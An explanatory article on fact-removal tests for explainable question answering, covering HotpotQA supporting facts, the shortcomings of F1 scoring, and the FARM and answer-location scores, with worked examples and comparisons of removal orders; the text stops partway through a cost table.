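# Fact-removal tests: does a question-answering model's answer depend on the facts it gives as its explanation?

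## Supporting facts and the gap between an answer and its explanation

Explainable question answering is the task of answering a question about a text and showing which parts of the text support the answer. A model built for this might return a date, a name or a number with two or three sentences from the articles it received, so that a reader can check the answer without reading all the articles. This works only if the answer came from those sentences, but a model can also return a correct answer with sentences that had little or no part in producing it. A fact-removal test checks for this by deleting the cited sentences from the text, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) introduced a score based on this test, the fact-removal score (FARM).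 The score was needed because explanations were usually graded by comparing them with sentences that people had marked, and this method gave high scores to explanations that did not explain the model's answer.

### HotpotQA

The models learned their task from HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues wanted multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining facts from two or more places. Crowd workers given arbitrary sets of paragraphs could rarely think of any, so Yang and colleagues followed the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of articles and showed each worker two linked paragraphs. To answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, one has to find out that this is Thom Yorke, then look up his birthday. Other questions compare two things of the same type, such as whether two bands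 come from the same country.

After writing a question, the worker also marked the sentences that determine the answer. These are the supporting facts, and each fact is one sentence that can be present in the text or missing from it. Some questions have only two supporting facts. The annotation lists five, from two articles, for a question about the former band of a singer who died just before the release of the album "Apple" (the answer is Malfunkshun). One of the five only describes his later band, Mother Love Bone, as an American rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987, and a reader could answer the question without it.

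In HotpotQA's "distractor" setting, a model receives a question and a context of ten paragraphs in shuffled order. The worker wrote the question from two of these paragraphs. The other eight come from a search of Wikipedia with the question as the query, so they tend to share its vocabulary without helping to answer it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the context for a test question has about 41 sentences on average, of which the annotators marked 2.4 as supporting facts. The model has to return an answer, which is "yes", "no" or text copied from the context, and an explanation, which is a list of the sentences it predicts to be relevant. These may differ from the supporting facts the annotators marked.

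### One model, two outputs

The baseline model of Yang and colleagues uses separate parts of the network to produce the answer and the explanation. A shared set of layers first turns the question and the paragraphs into numerical representations. One part then predicts whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a text span and, if it is a span, where it starts and ends. Another part gives each sentence a probability of being a supporting fact. Training reduces the sum of both parts' errors.

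Yang and colleagues found that training the model to pick out supporting facts as well as answer questions improved its answers slightly, from 56.2 to 58.3 points on the overlap score described below. But joint training does not make the answer depend on the sentences picked out. Schuff and colleagues worked with a later version of the baseline, whose training error has four terms: one for the type of answer, one each for the start and the end of the span, and one for the relevance of the sentences. Each term compares a single output with its annotation, and none compares the answer with the explanation, so the part of the model that answers can still copy its span from a sentence that the other part did not select as a supporting fact.

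One output of such a model has become the standard illustration. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, prints it in full. The question is "What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of?", and the model answers "900000 km²", which is correct. As its explanation it cites two sentences:

- Ghanzi is a town in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, in western Botswana.
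- Ghanzi's area is 117,910 km².

The context also contains a sentence that gives the extent of the Kalahari Desert as 900000 km², but the model leaves it out of the explanation. The explanation identifies which desert the question means, but the only figure in it is the wrong one. A reader who checks the answer against the cited sentences might well reject it.

Schuff and colleagues found two faults of this sort when they read the outputs of the baseline and its successor. The Kalahari sentence is a silent fact, which the model used but did not cite. The sentence on Ghanzi's area is an unused fact, which the model cited although it is unrelated to the answer. Schuff's master's thesis, *Explainable question answering beyond F1* (2020), had already described both faults.

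An explanation should contain everything the model used to reach its answer, because otherwise the reader cannot reconstruct how the model got there. It should also contain nothing else, because extra sentences make the reader look for a connection that does not exist. Both requirements apply to wrong answers as much as to right ones. Answer-explanation coupling is the degree to which a model meets these requirements, that is, how far its answer depends on the facts in the explanation and on no others. Coupling therefore concerns faithfulness (whether the explanation agrees with what the model relied on), not plausibility (whether it convinces a reader).

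Checking whether each answer comes from a sentence in the model's explanation gives a rough minimum for how common silent facts are. On HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions, Schuff and colleagues found that the baseline took 22.6% of its answers from sentences outside its explanation, while the improved version took 11.6%, or about 850 answers. (Answers copied from an article's title count as neither inside nor outside the explanation, because HotpotQA does not treat titles as facts.) The true number of silent facts is probably higher, because this check covers only the sentence that contains the answer. If the model had cited the Kalahari sentence but left out the one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, the check would have missed the omission.

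Unused facts are harder to identify by reading. A model that copies "900000 km²" from a sentence has certainly used that sentence, but it is only a reasonable guess that the model didn't use the sentence on Ghanzi's area. It may not even have used the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, since it could have picked the only desert whose area was given.

### Scoring by overlap

The HotpotQA leaderboard grades answers and explanations with the F1 score, a standard measure of overlap between what a model returned and what the annotators wrote down. It has two ingredients. Precision, P, is the share of the returned items that are also in the annotation. Recall, R, is the share of the annotated items that the model returned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

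F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For answer-F1 the items are words. If the annotated answer is "Firth of Clyde" and the model returns "Firth of Clyde, Scotland", three of its four words match, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and answer-F1 is 0.86. For supporting-fact F1 the items are sentences. Joint-F1, by which the leaderboard ranks models, combines the two by multiplying precision with precision and recall with recall:

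P(joint) = P(answer) × P(facts)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(facts)

It then takes the harmonic mean of these products. Yang and colleagues designed the score to be low when either half is poor. All three scores are computed for each question, then averaged over the test set, and papers usually report them multiplied by 100.

In the Ghanzi example, the answer is exactly right, so its precision and recall are both 1. The annotators marked two sentences, one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one that gives the size of the desert. The model returned two sentences, one of which matches, so supporting-fact precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, even though the explanation leaves out the only sentence that contains the answer. Joint precision and recall are both 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so joint F1 is also 0.5.

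The table below shows this real output next to three invented ones, in which the model mistakes the town's area for the desert's.

| Answer | Sentences cited | Answer-F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900000 km² (real output) | Ghanzi's location, Ghanzi's area | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 117,910 km² | Ghanzi's location, Ghanzi's area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 117,910 km² | Ghanzi's area | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
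| 117,910 km² | Ghanzi's location, the Kalahari's area | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The wrong answer gets an answer-F1 of 0.5 because one of its two "words", the unit, matches the right answer. If it had shared no words with the right answer, its answer-F1 and joint-F1 would be zero throughout.

The third row is the case Schuff and colleagues had in mind when they objected that F1 penalizes good explanations. A reader who sees the answer "117,910 km²" next to the explanation "Ghanzi's area is 117,910 km²" knows at once what went wrong. But the explanation scores zero because the annotators marked only the sentences that lead to the correct answer. In the last row, the model gives the same wrong answer and cites two sentences that contradict it. Those sentences receive full marks, and the joint-F1 equals that of the real output.

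The first two rows have the same cited sentences and the same supporting-fact F1, although those sentences contain the figure given in only one of the two answers. Supporting-fact F1 compares the model's list of supporting facts with the annotators' list, so it does not depend on the model's answer. Joint-F1 includes the answer, but only by comparing it with the annotated answer. Neither metric compares the model's answer with the model's explanation.

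In their 2022 paper, Schuff and colleagues built artificial systems that are extreme cases of this. One paired the annotated supporting facts with answers drawn at random from the context. Its supporting-fact F1 was 100, even though those facts had nothing to do with its answers. Its joint-F1 dropped to 1.9, which would have ranked it low on the leaderboard, but the drop occurred because the answers were wrong. A model that gave equally wrong answers and correctly reported the facts it used for each would have scored no better.

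The same paper appears to offer a starker case among real leaderboard entries. Two systems, S2G-large and a large version of Text-CAN, have almost the same joint-F1 (72.3 and 72.5) but very different answer-location scores (LocA), at 0.12 and 0.95. LocA measures, from 0 to 1, how often the answer text lies inside the explanation. The 0.12 is hard to believe because S2G-large reached 80 on answer-F1 and 88 on supporting-fact F1. It must often have returned the right answer along with the right sentences, which nearly always contain that answer. Schuff and colleagues did not have the positions of the answers in the text and searched for matching strings instead, so a difference in how the system formatted its answers may explain much of the gap.

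### What the annotations are good for

The sentences that people marked are still, on the whole, good evidence for the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues gave their baseline only the supporting facts to read, instead of all ten paragraphs, its answer-F1 rose from 58.3 to 67.0. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of the task, argues for continuing to score supporting facts. The best system there reached 51.6 on answer-F1 but only 40.5 on joint-F1, a difference that answer scores alone would not show. Scoring the sentences shows when evidence selection has failed, and it keeps an unsupported answer from counting as a full success.

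*XHotpotQA* acknowledges that the labels are not exhaustive, since a model may find another chain of sentences that leads to the same answer. A model can therefore lose marks for an explanation that accurately reports what it used. People also don't agree closely on which sentences belong. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers redo 1,000 questions. The original worker's answer and list of sentences both matched theirs exactly in only 52.3% of cases, even when the best-matching reference was chosen each time.

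Researchers still score language models in this way, and the answer and supporting-fact scores often move separately. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a new method raised the share of HotpotQA questions that GPT-4.1 Mini answered exactly right from 34.5% to 58.8%, while supporting-fact F1 rose by only three points. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports a small language model that cited the right article titles more reliably (71.6%) than it answered correctly (53.5%), and warns against merging the two figures. The first figure is called "citation fidelity", but it measures agreement with the annotated titles, not with whatever the model relied on.

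*Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a method for refining the instructions given to a language model, in this case GPT-4o. An early version drew lessons only from how answers were reached, and answer-F1 rose while supporting-fact F1 fell. The paper interprets this as a sign that the answers had become decoupled from the model's choice of supporting sentences. That may be right, but supporting-fact F1 would also fall if the model had begun to use different sentences from the annotators' and to cite exactly those. Its answers would then depend on the cited sentences as much as before, or more. Overlap scores cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because both produce the same two lists of sentences. Distinguishing them requires changing the text that the model reads and observing the effect on its answer.

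## The fact-removal score and how it is calculated

The fact-removal score (FARM) combines how often a model's answers change when a tester deletes facts from the explanation with how often they change when the tester deletes facts from the rest of the context. Schuff and colleagues derived the score from an ideal case in which the explanation contains exactly the facts that the model used. In that case, deleting the first of those facts should change the answer, as long as no other sentence provides the same information. Deleting facts from outside the explanation should not change the answer. An earlier form of the test appeared in the thesis *Explainable question answering beyond F1*, and Schuff describes FARM as unifying the more detailed scores used there.

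### Procedure

The test requires a model, a set of questions with their contexts, and a number k, which is the most facts the tester will remove from a context at once. Schuff and colleagues mainly used k = 4. For each question, the tester does the following:

1. Run the model on the question and the full context, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Delete up to k facts in the explanation from the context, starting with the one the model rated most relevant.
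3. Run the model on the same question with the reduced context, and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
4. Restore the full context, delete up to k facts that the model left out of its explanation, run the model again and compare.

After the last question, the tester counts the changes and calculates two shares:

c_rel(k) = (questions whose answer changed after the removal of up to k predicted-relevant facts) / (all questions)

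c_irr(k) = (questions whose answer changed after the removal of up to k predicted-irrelevant facts) / (all questions)

The score combines them:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

All three values lie between 0 and 1, though Schuff and colleagues report them as percentages. A higher FARM is meant to indicate a better explanation.

If an explanation contains fewer than k facts, as many do, the tester removes the whole explanation and nothing else. The same rule applies to the facts outside the explanation, but a HotpotQA context usually has dozens of those. With k = 4 and a two-sentence explanation, the test therefore compares removing two cited facts with removing four uncited ones. This puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because removing four facts is more likely to change an answer than removing two.

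The removal is cumulative, so at k = 2 both of the top-ranked facts are missing. The formulas compare only the original answer and the answer after the last deletion. If an answer changes after the first deletion and changes back after the second, it counts as changed at k = 1 and unchanged at k = 2. The shares therefore do not have to rise with k.

For a single value of k, the test takes three model runs per question, or 22,215 runs for the 7,405 development questions of HotpotQA. Calculating the score for every k from 1 to 4 takes up to nine runs per question (66,645 in total), though fewer in practice, because once all the facts in a short explanation have been removed, a larger k gives the same context again. This takes little compute for the models that Schuff and colleagues tested, which have about 100 million parameters each, but it can be expensive for a large language model. Testing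 fewer questions saves money but makes the results less precise. The 95% margin of error on either share is at most about one percentage point with all 7,405 questions, but can be as much as ten with 100 questions.

### Testing without annotations

The formulas do not use the annotated answer or supporting facts, so a tester can apply them to questions that nobody has annotated, such as those users type into a working system. They also work when the model's answer is wrong. If a model copies a wrong answer from a sentence it cites, deleting that sentence should change the answer, and the explanation gets credit that it would not get under supporting-fact F1.

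The test requires the contexts and a model that the tester can rerun. HotpotQA's organizers keep the test questions private and return only overlap scores for submitted models, so Schuff and colleagues calculated FARM on the development questions.

The formulas do not check whether answers are correct, so a useless model can also get a high score. Suppose a model picks one sentence, cites it and returns its first three words as the answer to any question. Deleting that sentence almost always changes the answer, and deleting others does not, so FARM is close to 1 even though nearly every answer is wrong. The score measures only how much the answer depends on the cited facts, so it should be reported with a measure of accuracy such as answer-F1.

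### A worked example

The table below shows the outputs of an invented model on five questions, with k = 2. The first four questions are based on HotpotQA examples. The model cites one fact for the third question and two for each of the others.

| Question | Answer with full context | After removal of cited facts | After removal of uncited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the singer of Radiohead born? | 7 October 1968 | 1985 (changed) | 7 October 1968 |
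| What is the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of? | 900000 km² | 900000 km² | 117,910 km² (changed) |
| What was the former band of the singer who died just before the release of "Apple"? | Mother Love Bone | Malfunkshun (changed) | Mother Love Bone |
| Are these two bands from the same country? | yes | yes | yes |
| Which river is longer, the Tay or the Clyde? | Tay | Clyde (changed) | Clyde (changed) |

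Removing cited facts changed three of the five answers, so c_rel(2) = 3/5 = 0.6. Removing uncited facts changed two, so c_irr(2) = 2/5 = 0.4. The score is:

FARM(2) = 0.6 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.43

On the Radiohead question, the model behaved as a well-coupled model should. The Ghanzi answer again came from the uncited sentence on the Kalahari, and only deleting that sentence changed it. The third answer was wrong at first, but the model answered correctly after the tester deleted the only cited fact. This counts as a change like any other.

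Measuring the drop in correct answers would have given a different result. If "yes" is the right answer to the fourth question, the model answered four questions correctly before the cited facts were removed and three afterward, a drop of only 0.2. Three answers changed, but one changed from wrong to right and offset one of the losses. A test based on accuracy would also need annotated answers.

### How the formula behaves

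FARM is 1, its ideal value, only when c_rel = 1 and c_irr = 0. It is 0 whenever c_rel = 0, whatever the value of c_irr. Because c_irr affects only the denominator, which ranges from 1 to 2, changes caused by removing uncited facts can at most halve the score.

The table below compares FARM with the plain difference, c_rel − c_irr. All the values are invented except those for the HotpotQA baseline, which come from Schuff and colleagues.

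| Case | c_rel | c_irr | FARM | c_rel − c_irr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every removal changes every answer | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| HotpotQA baseline, k = 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cited facts matter for some answers, uncited facts for none | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Uncited facts matter more than cited ones | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.32 | −0.3 |
| Both matter equally, for few answers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0 |
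| No removal changes any answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only uncited facts matter | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, deleting any group of facts has the same effect, so the explanation gives no information about what the answer depends on. Yet the score is 0.5, higher than the 0.4 in the fourth row, where the model's answers changed only when it lost facts it had cited. The real baseline has almost the same score as the second row, even though deleting cited facts changed its answers two and a half times as often as deleting uncited ones.

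More generally, if both shares equal c, the score is c / (1 + c), not zero. It rises from 0.17 at c = 0.2 to 0.33 at c = 0.5 and 0.5 at c = 1. A model can therefore improve its FARM just by changing its answers more often when facts are removed, whether or not it cited those facts. A score above 0.5 is possible only if c_rel is greater than c_irr. A score of 0.5 or less could come from a model whose answers depend on uncited facts at least as much as on cited ones.

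The penalty for c_irr is also weakest at low scores, where it would be most useful. For a model to keep the same score F, c_rel must equal F × (1 + c_irr). At a FARM of 0.3, a model can therefore offset a ten-point increase in c_irr with a three-point increase in c_rel, while at a FARM of 0.8 it needs an eight-point increase.

The plain difference gives the two shares equal weight. It is zero when the cited facts matter no more than the rest, and negative when they matter less. These are good reasons to prefer it, but it can give the same result for models that behave differently. A model with shares of 0.9 and 0.5 has a difference of 0.4, as does a model with shares of 0.4 and 0. The first model's answers nearly always depend on the cited facts but often on others as well, which might indicate silent facts or a model whose answers can change after any edit to the text. Most of the second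 model's answers stay the same whichever facts are removed, so it may be citing facts that it does not use, or the context may contain the same facts twice. A developer would look for different faults in these two models, but neither FARM nor the difference would indicate which to look for.

So both shares should appear next to any combined score. Schuff and colleagues reported both and plotted them for each k from 0 to 4. The plain difference ranks the five models they tested in the same order as FARM(4), but the choice of formula could affect the ranking of other models, particularly those with a low c_rel or a high c_irr.

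Even the two shares don't show how the changes combine within each question. In the worked example, two answers changed only after cited facts were removed, one (about the Kalahari) changed only after uncited facts were removed, one changed both times and one never changed. Another model could have the same shares of 0.6 and 0.4 with one answer that changes only after cited facts are removed, none that changes only after uncited facts are removed, two that change both times and two that never change. A tester who has the outputs can report these four counts without running the model again.

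Neither share depends directly on the length of the explanation. If a model cites all 41 sentences of its context, no uncited facts remain to delete, so c_irr is 0. If it also ranks the sentences well, its top four include those it used, so c_rel(4) is high and FARM(4) is close to 1, even though a reader learns nothing from an explanation that consists of the entire text. Unused facts lower the score only when they rank high enough to displace used ones among the k deletions. The average number of cited facts is therefore worth reporting too. A model cannot score well by citing nothing, because its c_rel would be 0.

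### What counts as a changed answer

The formulas count an answer as changed if it does not equal the original answer, but Schuff and colleagues do not define "equal". The strictest reading is a character-by-character comparison. Programs that score question answering usually convert answers to lower case and remove punctuation and articles first, so that "the Firth of Clyde" equals "Firth of Clyde". Schuff and colleagues do not say whether FARM does the same, but they link to a code repository, and anyone who wants to reproduce the published figures should use the comparison rule in that code.

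A string comparison that ignores articles and punctuation would still treat "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" and "Firth of Clyde" as different answers, although Schuff and colleagues accepted them as equivalent when they judged answers by hand for their user study. If a model adds the name of the country after an irrelevant sentence is removed, the comparison counts the answer as changed, even though a reader would consider it the same.

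The opposite error is also possible, because many answers in HotpotQA are short strings that can occur more than once in a context. If a model copies "1987" from one sentence and, after that sentence is removed, copies "1987" from another, the answer counts as unchanged even though its source has changed. Comparing the answers' positions in the text would detect this, but it works only for models that copy their answers from the context.

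Differences in wording are a much bigger problem for language models that write their answers freely. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) criticized string comparison for treating correct answers as false when they share no words with the annotated answer, and proposed comparing meanings instead. The paper dealt with comparing a model's answer to an annotated one, but the same objection applies to comparing two answers from one model. But a similarity score needs a cut-off, and it's hard to find one that suits every kind of answer. "7 October 1968" and "8 October 1968" are nearly identical in text and meaning, yet they are different answers to a question about a birthday.

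A second language model can also judge whether two answers are equivalent. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) uses a judge that is not one of the models under evaluation to compare answers to 50 HotpotQA questions with the annotated answers. It removes no facts from the context, but a removal test could use a judge in the same way. The judge will make mistakes, so a tester would need to check a sample of its decisions by hand.

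A worse criterion for deciding whether an answer has changed can raise FARM. Suppose 30% of a model's answers really depend on the cited facts and none depend on uncited ones, so that FARM should be 0.3. Suppose also that the model rewords a random half of its answers each time it runs. A string comparison counts these as changes, so c_rel rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and c_irr rises to 0.5. FARM then rises to 0.65 / 1.5 = 0.43, while the plain difference, c_rel − c_irr, falls from 0.3 to 0.15. A tester can measure how often answers change without any facts being removed by running the model twice on the full context and counting the answers that differ. If the model generates its answers with some randomness, this check is necessary whatever the criterion.

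A yes-or-no criterion also misses changes in the model's confidence. In the models that Schuff and colleagues tested, the probability of an answer span is the product of two probabilities, one for its first word and one for its last. Suppose removing the cited facts lowers both from 0.9 to 0.6, so the span's probability falls from 0.81 to 0.36. If no other span has a higher probability, the model returns the same answer, and the removal counts as having no effect. When two candidates have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny shift is enough to count as a changed answer. Averaging the drop in probability would record both cases more accurately, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. The result is also not a share of answers, so the FARM formula would have to be adjusted to use it. And because users usually see only the answer, a drop in probability is further from what they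 experience.

Refusals did not arise in the original test, because those models always return "yes", "no" or a span of text. A language model may reply that it does not know. If it answered the question with the full context but declines after losing the cited facts, its answer has changed. Two refusals in different words are the same outcome, but a string comparison would treat them as different. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring* identifies refusals with a fixed list of phrases such as "I don't know" and "cannot answer". Such a list is simple and repeatable, but it misses refusals phrased in other ways. Questions that the model declined to answer even with the full context are best left out of the count, because there is no answer to explain.

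For these reasons, it is useful to count unchanged answers, changed answers and refusals separately after each removal. A tester can still add the last two counts together to calculate FARM.

### The answer-location score

Schuff and colleagues proposed a second measure of coupling that requires no removal. The answer-location score (LocA) is based on whether the model copied its answer from inside its explanation. Let I be the number of answers that lie inside the explanation, O the number that lie outside it and A the total number of answers. The score has the same form as FARM, with the share inside divided by one plus the share outside:

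LocA = (I/A) / (1 + O/A) = I / (A + O)

If every answer comes from some sentence, then A = I + O, and a model scores 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 with half its answers inside the explanation and 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 with 90% inside. The two shares in LocA cannot rise together, as they can in FARM, because an answer cannot be both inside and outside the explanation.

In HotpotQA, however, many answers are neither inside nor outside the explanation. Some come from article titles, and an answer of "yes" or "no" has no location. For the baseline, 54.9% of answers were inside the explanation, 22.6% were outside, and the remaining 22.5% counted toward A only, which gives a LocA of 0.45. If the baseline had cited every sentence that it copied an answer from, its LocA would still have been only 0.78.

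In 2022, Schuff and colleagues used a text-matching version of LocA for leaderboard systems. This version does not seem to have the same limit, since one system scored 0.95, probably because the first sentence of a Wikipedia article usually repeats the title, so a text search finds the answer there. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

LocA needs only one model run per question and identifies individual answers that come from uncited sentences. But it checks only where the answer's text came from, so it misses any uncited sentence that the model needed to choose that text. It also doesn't detect cited facts that the model didn't use, so a model that cites its whole context never has an answer outside its explanation. Nor can it be applied to "yes" or "no" answers. Removal can be informative in all of these cases except when the model cites everything, because it measures a sentence's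 effect on the answer, whether or not the sentence contains the answer's text.

Unlike LocA, a removal test can miss a silent fact. In the real Ghanzi example, LocA immediately identifies the silent fact, the sentence on the size of the Kalahari, while a removal test finds it only if the tester deletes it. A context of average length with two cited facts has about 39 uncited ones, and with k = 4 the tester deletes four of them. If the Kalahari sentence is not among the four, the answer will probably stay the same, and the test will count those uncited facts as irrelevant, as the model predicted.

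## Which facts to remove first, and how many

Whether a removal test finds a silent fact depends on which uncited facts the tester deletes. The choice of cited facts also matters if the explanation contains more facts than the tester removes. Schuff and colleagues delete cited facts in order of predicted relevance, highest first, because they expect the more relevant facts to influence the model's reasoning most.

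This assumption can be wrong because the model learned its relevance ratings from the annotators' choices, not from the effect of each sentence on its answer. The model may rate a sentence at 0.9 because annotators nearly always mark sentences of that kind, yet copy its answer from a sentence it rated at 0.6.

### Deletion curves

Researchers in image recognition were already deleting inputs in order of importance. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this method to compare heatmaps, which color the parts of an image by how much they contributed to a classifier's decision. They replaced the pixels in a heatmap's highest-ranked 9-by-9-pixel region with random values and measured how far the classifier's score for its original decision fell. They then repeated this down the ranking, without restoring earlier regions,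 until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They called this order "most relevant first".

If a heatmap is accurate, the score should drop steeply at the start. Samek and colleagues summarized each curve by its average drop, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = [(f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1)

Here f₀ is the score for the intact image, f₁ is the score after one deletion, and L is the total number of deletions. The final figure is the average over all images.

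They also deleted regions in random order as a baseline. On one collection of photographs, heatmaps from sensitivity analysis, a common method, had a smaller area than the random order. Without a random baseline, a tester cannot discover that a ranking is worse than chance.

Deleting the least relevant parts first gives a second curve, which should stay high for as long as possible. The gap between the two curves measures how well the ranking separates relevant parts from irrelevant ones. FARM similarly compares cited and uncited facts, but it counts changed answers instead of measuring a drop in the score, and it stops after a few deletions.

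### Comparing removal orders

Suppose a model cites three facts, A, B and C, with relevance ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Its answer depends only on C, so it changes whenever C is removed. The table below shows the result of cumulative removal.

| Order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing relevance (A, B, C) | unchanged | unchanged | changed |
| Increasing relevance (C, B, A) | changed | changed | changed |
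| Random | changed with probability 1/3 | changed with probability 2/3 | changed |
| Greedy, by measured effect (C first) | changed | changed | changed |

At k = 3 the whole explanation is gone, so every deletion order leaves the same context, without A, B or C. The orders therefore give the same result, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

This limits the effect of the order that Schuff and colleagues chose. The improved baseline has a precision of 78% and a recall of 85% on supporting facts, so it must cite only slightly more sentences on average than the 2.4 that annotators marked. Removing four facts (k = 4) usually removes the entire explanation, so the order would make little difference to c_rel(4). It has much more effect on c_rel(1).

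When the test removes facts in order of decreasing relevance, the answer may stay the same at k = 1 either because it doesn't depend on the explanation or because the model ranked the facts badly. In the example, the explanation contains the fact that matters, but the model ranked it last. This mistake would not affect a reader who sees the three sentences without their ratings.

Removing facts in order of increasing relevance is a better way to look for unused ones. The least relevant sentence in the explanation is removed first, and if the answer stays the same, that sentence may be superfluous. Random order is mainly useful as a baseline, which is how Samek and colleagues used it.

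In a greedy order, the tester chooses each fact by the measured effect of deleting it, not by the model's ratings. The tester deletes and restores each fact in turn, permanently deletes the one whose removal had the largest effect, and repeats this with the remaining facts. Several deletions may change the answer, or none may, so the tester usually has to compare how much each deletion lowers the probability of the original answer.

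*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) uses a greedy method that works in the opposite direction. At each step, it removes the token (a word or part of a word) from a language model's written reasoning whose loss does the least damage. According to the paper, this method captures interactions between tokens because it reassesses each token as the text shrinks, but it looks only one step ahead and may not find the best set.

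A greedy order would also distort the comparison between cited and uncited facts. At the first step, the tester would pick the most damaging fact from perhaps three cited ones, but from 39 uncited ones. With more candidates, at least one deletion is more likely to change the answer for some incidental reason, so c_irr would rise more than c_rel.

### Removing one fact at a time, or all of them

Single removal does not require an order, because the tester restores each fact before deleting the next. In the example, the answer changes when C is removed but not when A or B is, which identifies C as the fact that matters. Cumulative removal in decreasing order does not identify C, because the answer changes only when all three facts are missing.

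Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, tested how well single removal identifies an important fact. Their model filled in a blank in a sentence using database entries and sentences from the web. They mixed in fake facts, which they made by taking another question's facts and swapping in names from the current question. They kept the 2,661 questions that the model still answered correctly and checked whether each method's top-ranked fact was real.

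Single removal, which ranked the facts by how far the score of the model's answer fell, chose a real fact 97% of the time. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many random deletions, did so 85% of the time with 1,000 deletions per question. The best ranking based on the model's attention weights did so 80% of the time, and random choice 55%. This is good evidence that single removal can find one fact that matters, but the experiment did not test whether it finds all of them.

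*ProvenAI* gives an example of single removal with whole documents. A language model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two articles that the annotators had used. When the ten retrieved documents were removed one at a time, one of the cited documents had only a weak influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. The paper counts both kinds of change together, so c_irr cannot be calculated from this result.

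*CUE-R* (2026) tests only one passage per question, which it removes, replaces or duplicates. It first selects a passage that the model referred to and whose title matches an annotated supporting article, or otherwise any other passage that the model used. If there is none, it selects a retrieved passage with a matching title, or failing that, the passage that the search ranked highest. Every question therefore has a target, but some targets are passages that the model never cited. To measure coupling, a tester would have to count those cases separately.

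A tester can also delete the whole explanation at once. This takes one extra run and doesn't require choosing an order or a value of k. In the example, the answer changes, as it should, but it would also have changed if all three facts had mattered.

### Searching for the smallest set

A tester can also skip the ranking and search for the smallest set of facts whose removal changes the answer. In the example, that set is C alone. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) looked for the fewest words they had to delete from a text to change a classifier's decision. They used reinforcement learning, in which a second model learns by trial and error which words to delete.

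A more direct method is to try removing each fact alone, then each pair, then each set of three. *CREDENCE* (2023) does this with sentences to explain why a search engine ranks a document highly, stopping when a deletion drops the document out of the top results. Among sets of the same size, it starts with those whose sentences share the most words with the query. Because it tries every set of one size before moving to the next, the first set that works is as small as possible.

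*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents that a search step has put in its context. The method orders sets of equal size by the total relevance of their documents, estimated from either the model's attention or the search engine's scores. The search stops when the answer changes or when it reaches its limit on model runs. If it reaches the limit first, an untested set may still change the answer. A follow-up, *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), looks for rules linking the retrieved sources to the model's output, and skips sets that cannot lead to a valid rule.

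The smallest set of facts whose removal changes an answer can leave out facts that the model used. The answer to the Radiohead question depends on two sentences, but deleting either one may change it, so the search would stop after finding one.

Rorseth and colleagues also offer the reverse search, which starts with no documents and looks for the smallest set that produces a given answer. In one demonstration, a language model had to count how often Novak Djokovic was Player of the Year between 2010 and 2019, using one document for each year. Their tool returned all five documents for the years he won. Deleting any one of these would probably have reduced the count to four, so a search for the smallest deletion that changes the answer might have returned only one document.

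Research on multi-hop fact verification, where a model judges a claim by combining several pieces of evidence, has a similar method called erasure search. *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) describes it as a search for the largest part of the input that can be removed without changing the verdict. Whatever remains is the explanation. For the Radiohead question, both sentences would remain if the model needed both.

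One of Si and colleagues' datasets has five pieces of evidence per claim, so there are only 32 combinations of whole pieces to try, but they also wanted to select individual words. They therefore trained two small networks to predict which sentences and which words to keep, and left the model that judges the claims unchanged. The training also rewards the sentence network for matching the sentences that people marked as evidence, so its selection may partly reflect what people consider relevant. This makes it less suitable as a test of what the model used.

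### Cost

The table below shows how many times the tester must run the model for one question, including the first run on the full context. The middle column is for the example with three cited facts and k = 3. The last column is for an average HotpotQA context of 41 sentences with k = 4, where the tester may delete any sentence.

| Procedure | Three cited facts | All 41 sentences |
|---|---|---|
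| Whole explanation | 2 | 2 |
| One fixed order, all values of k | 4 | 5 |
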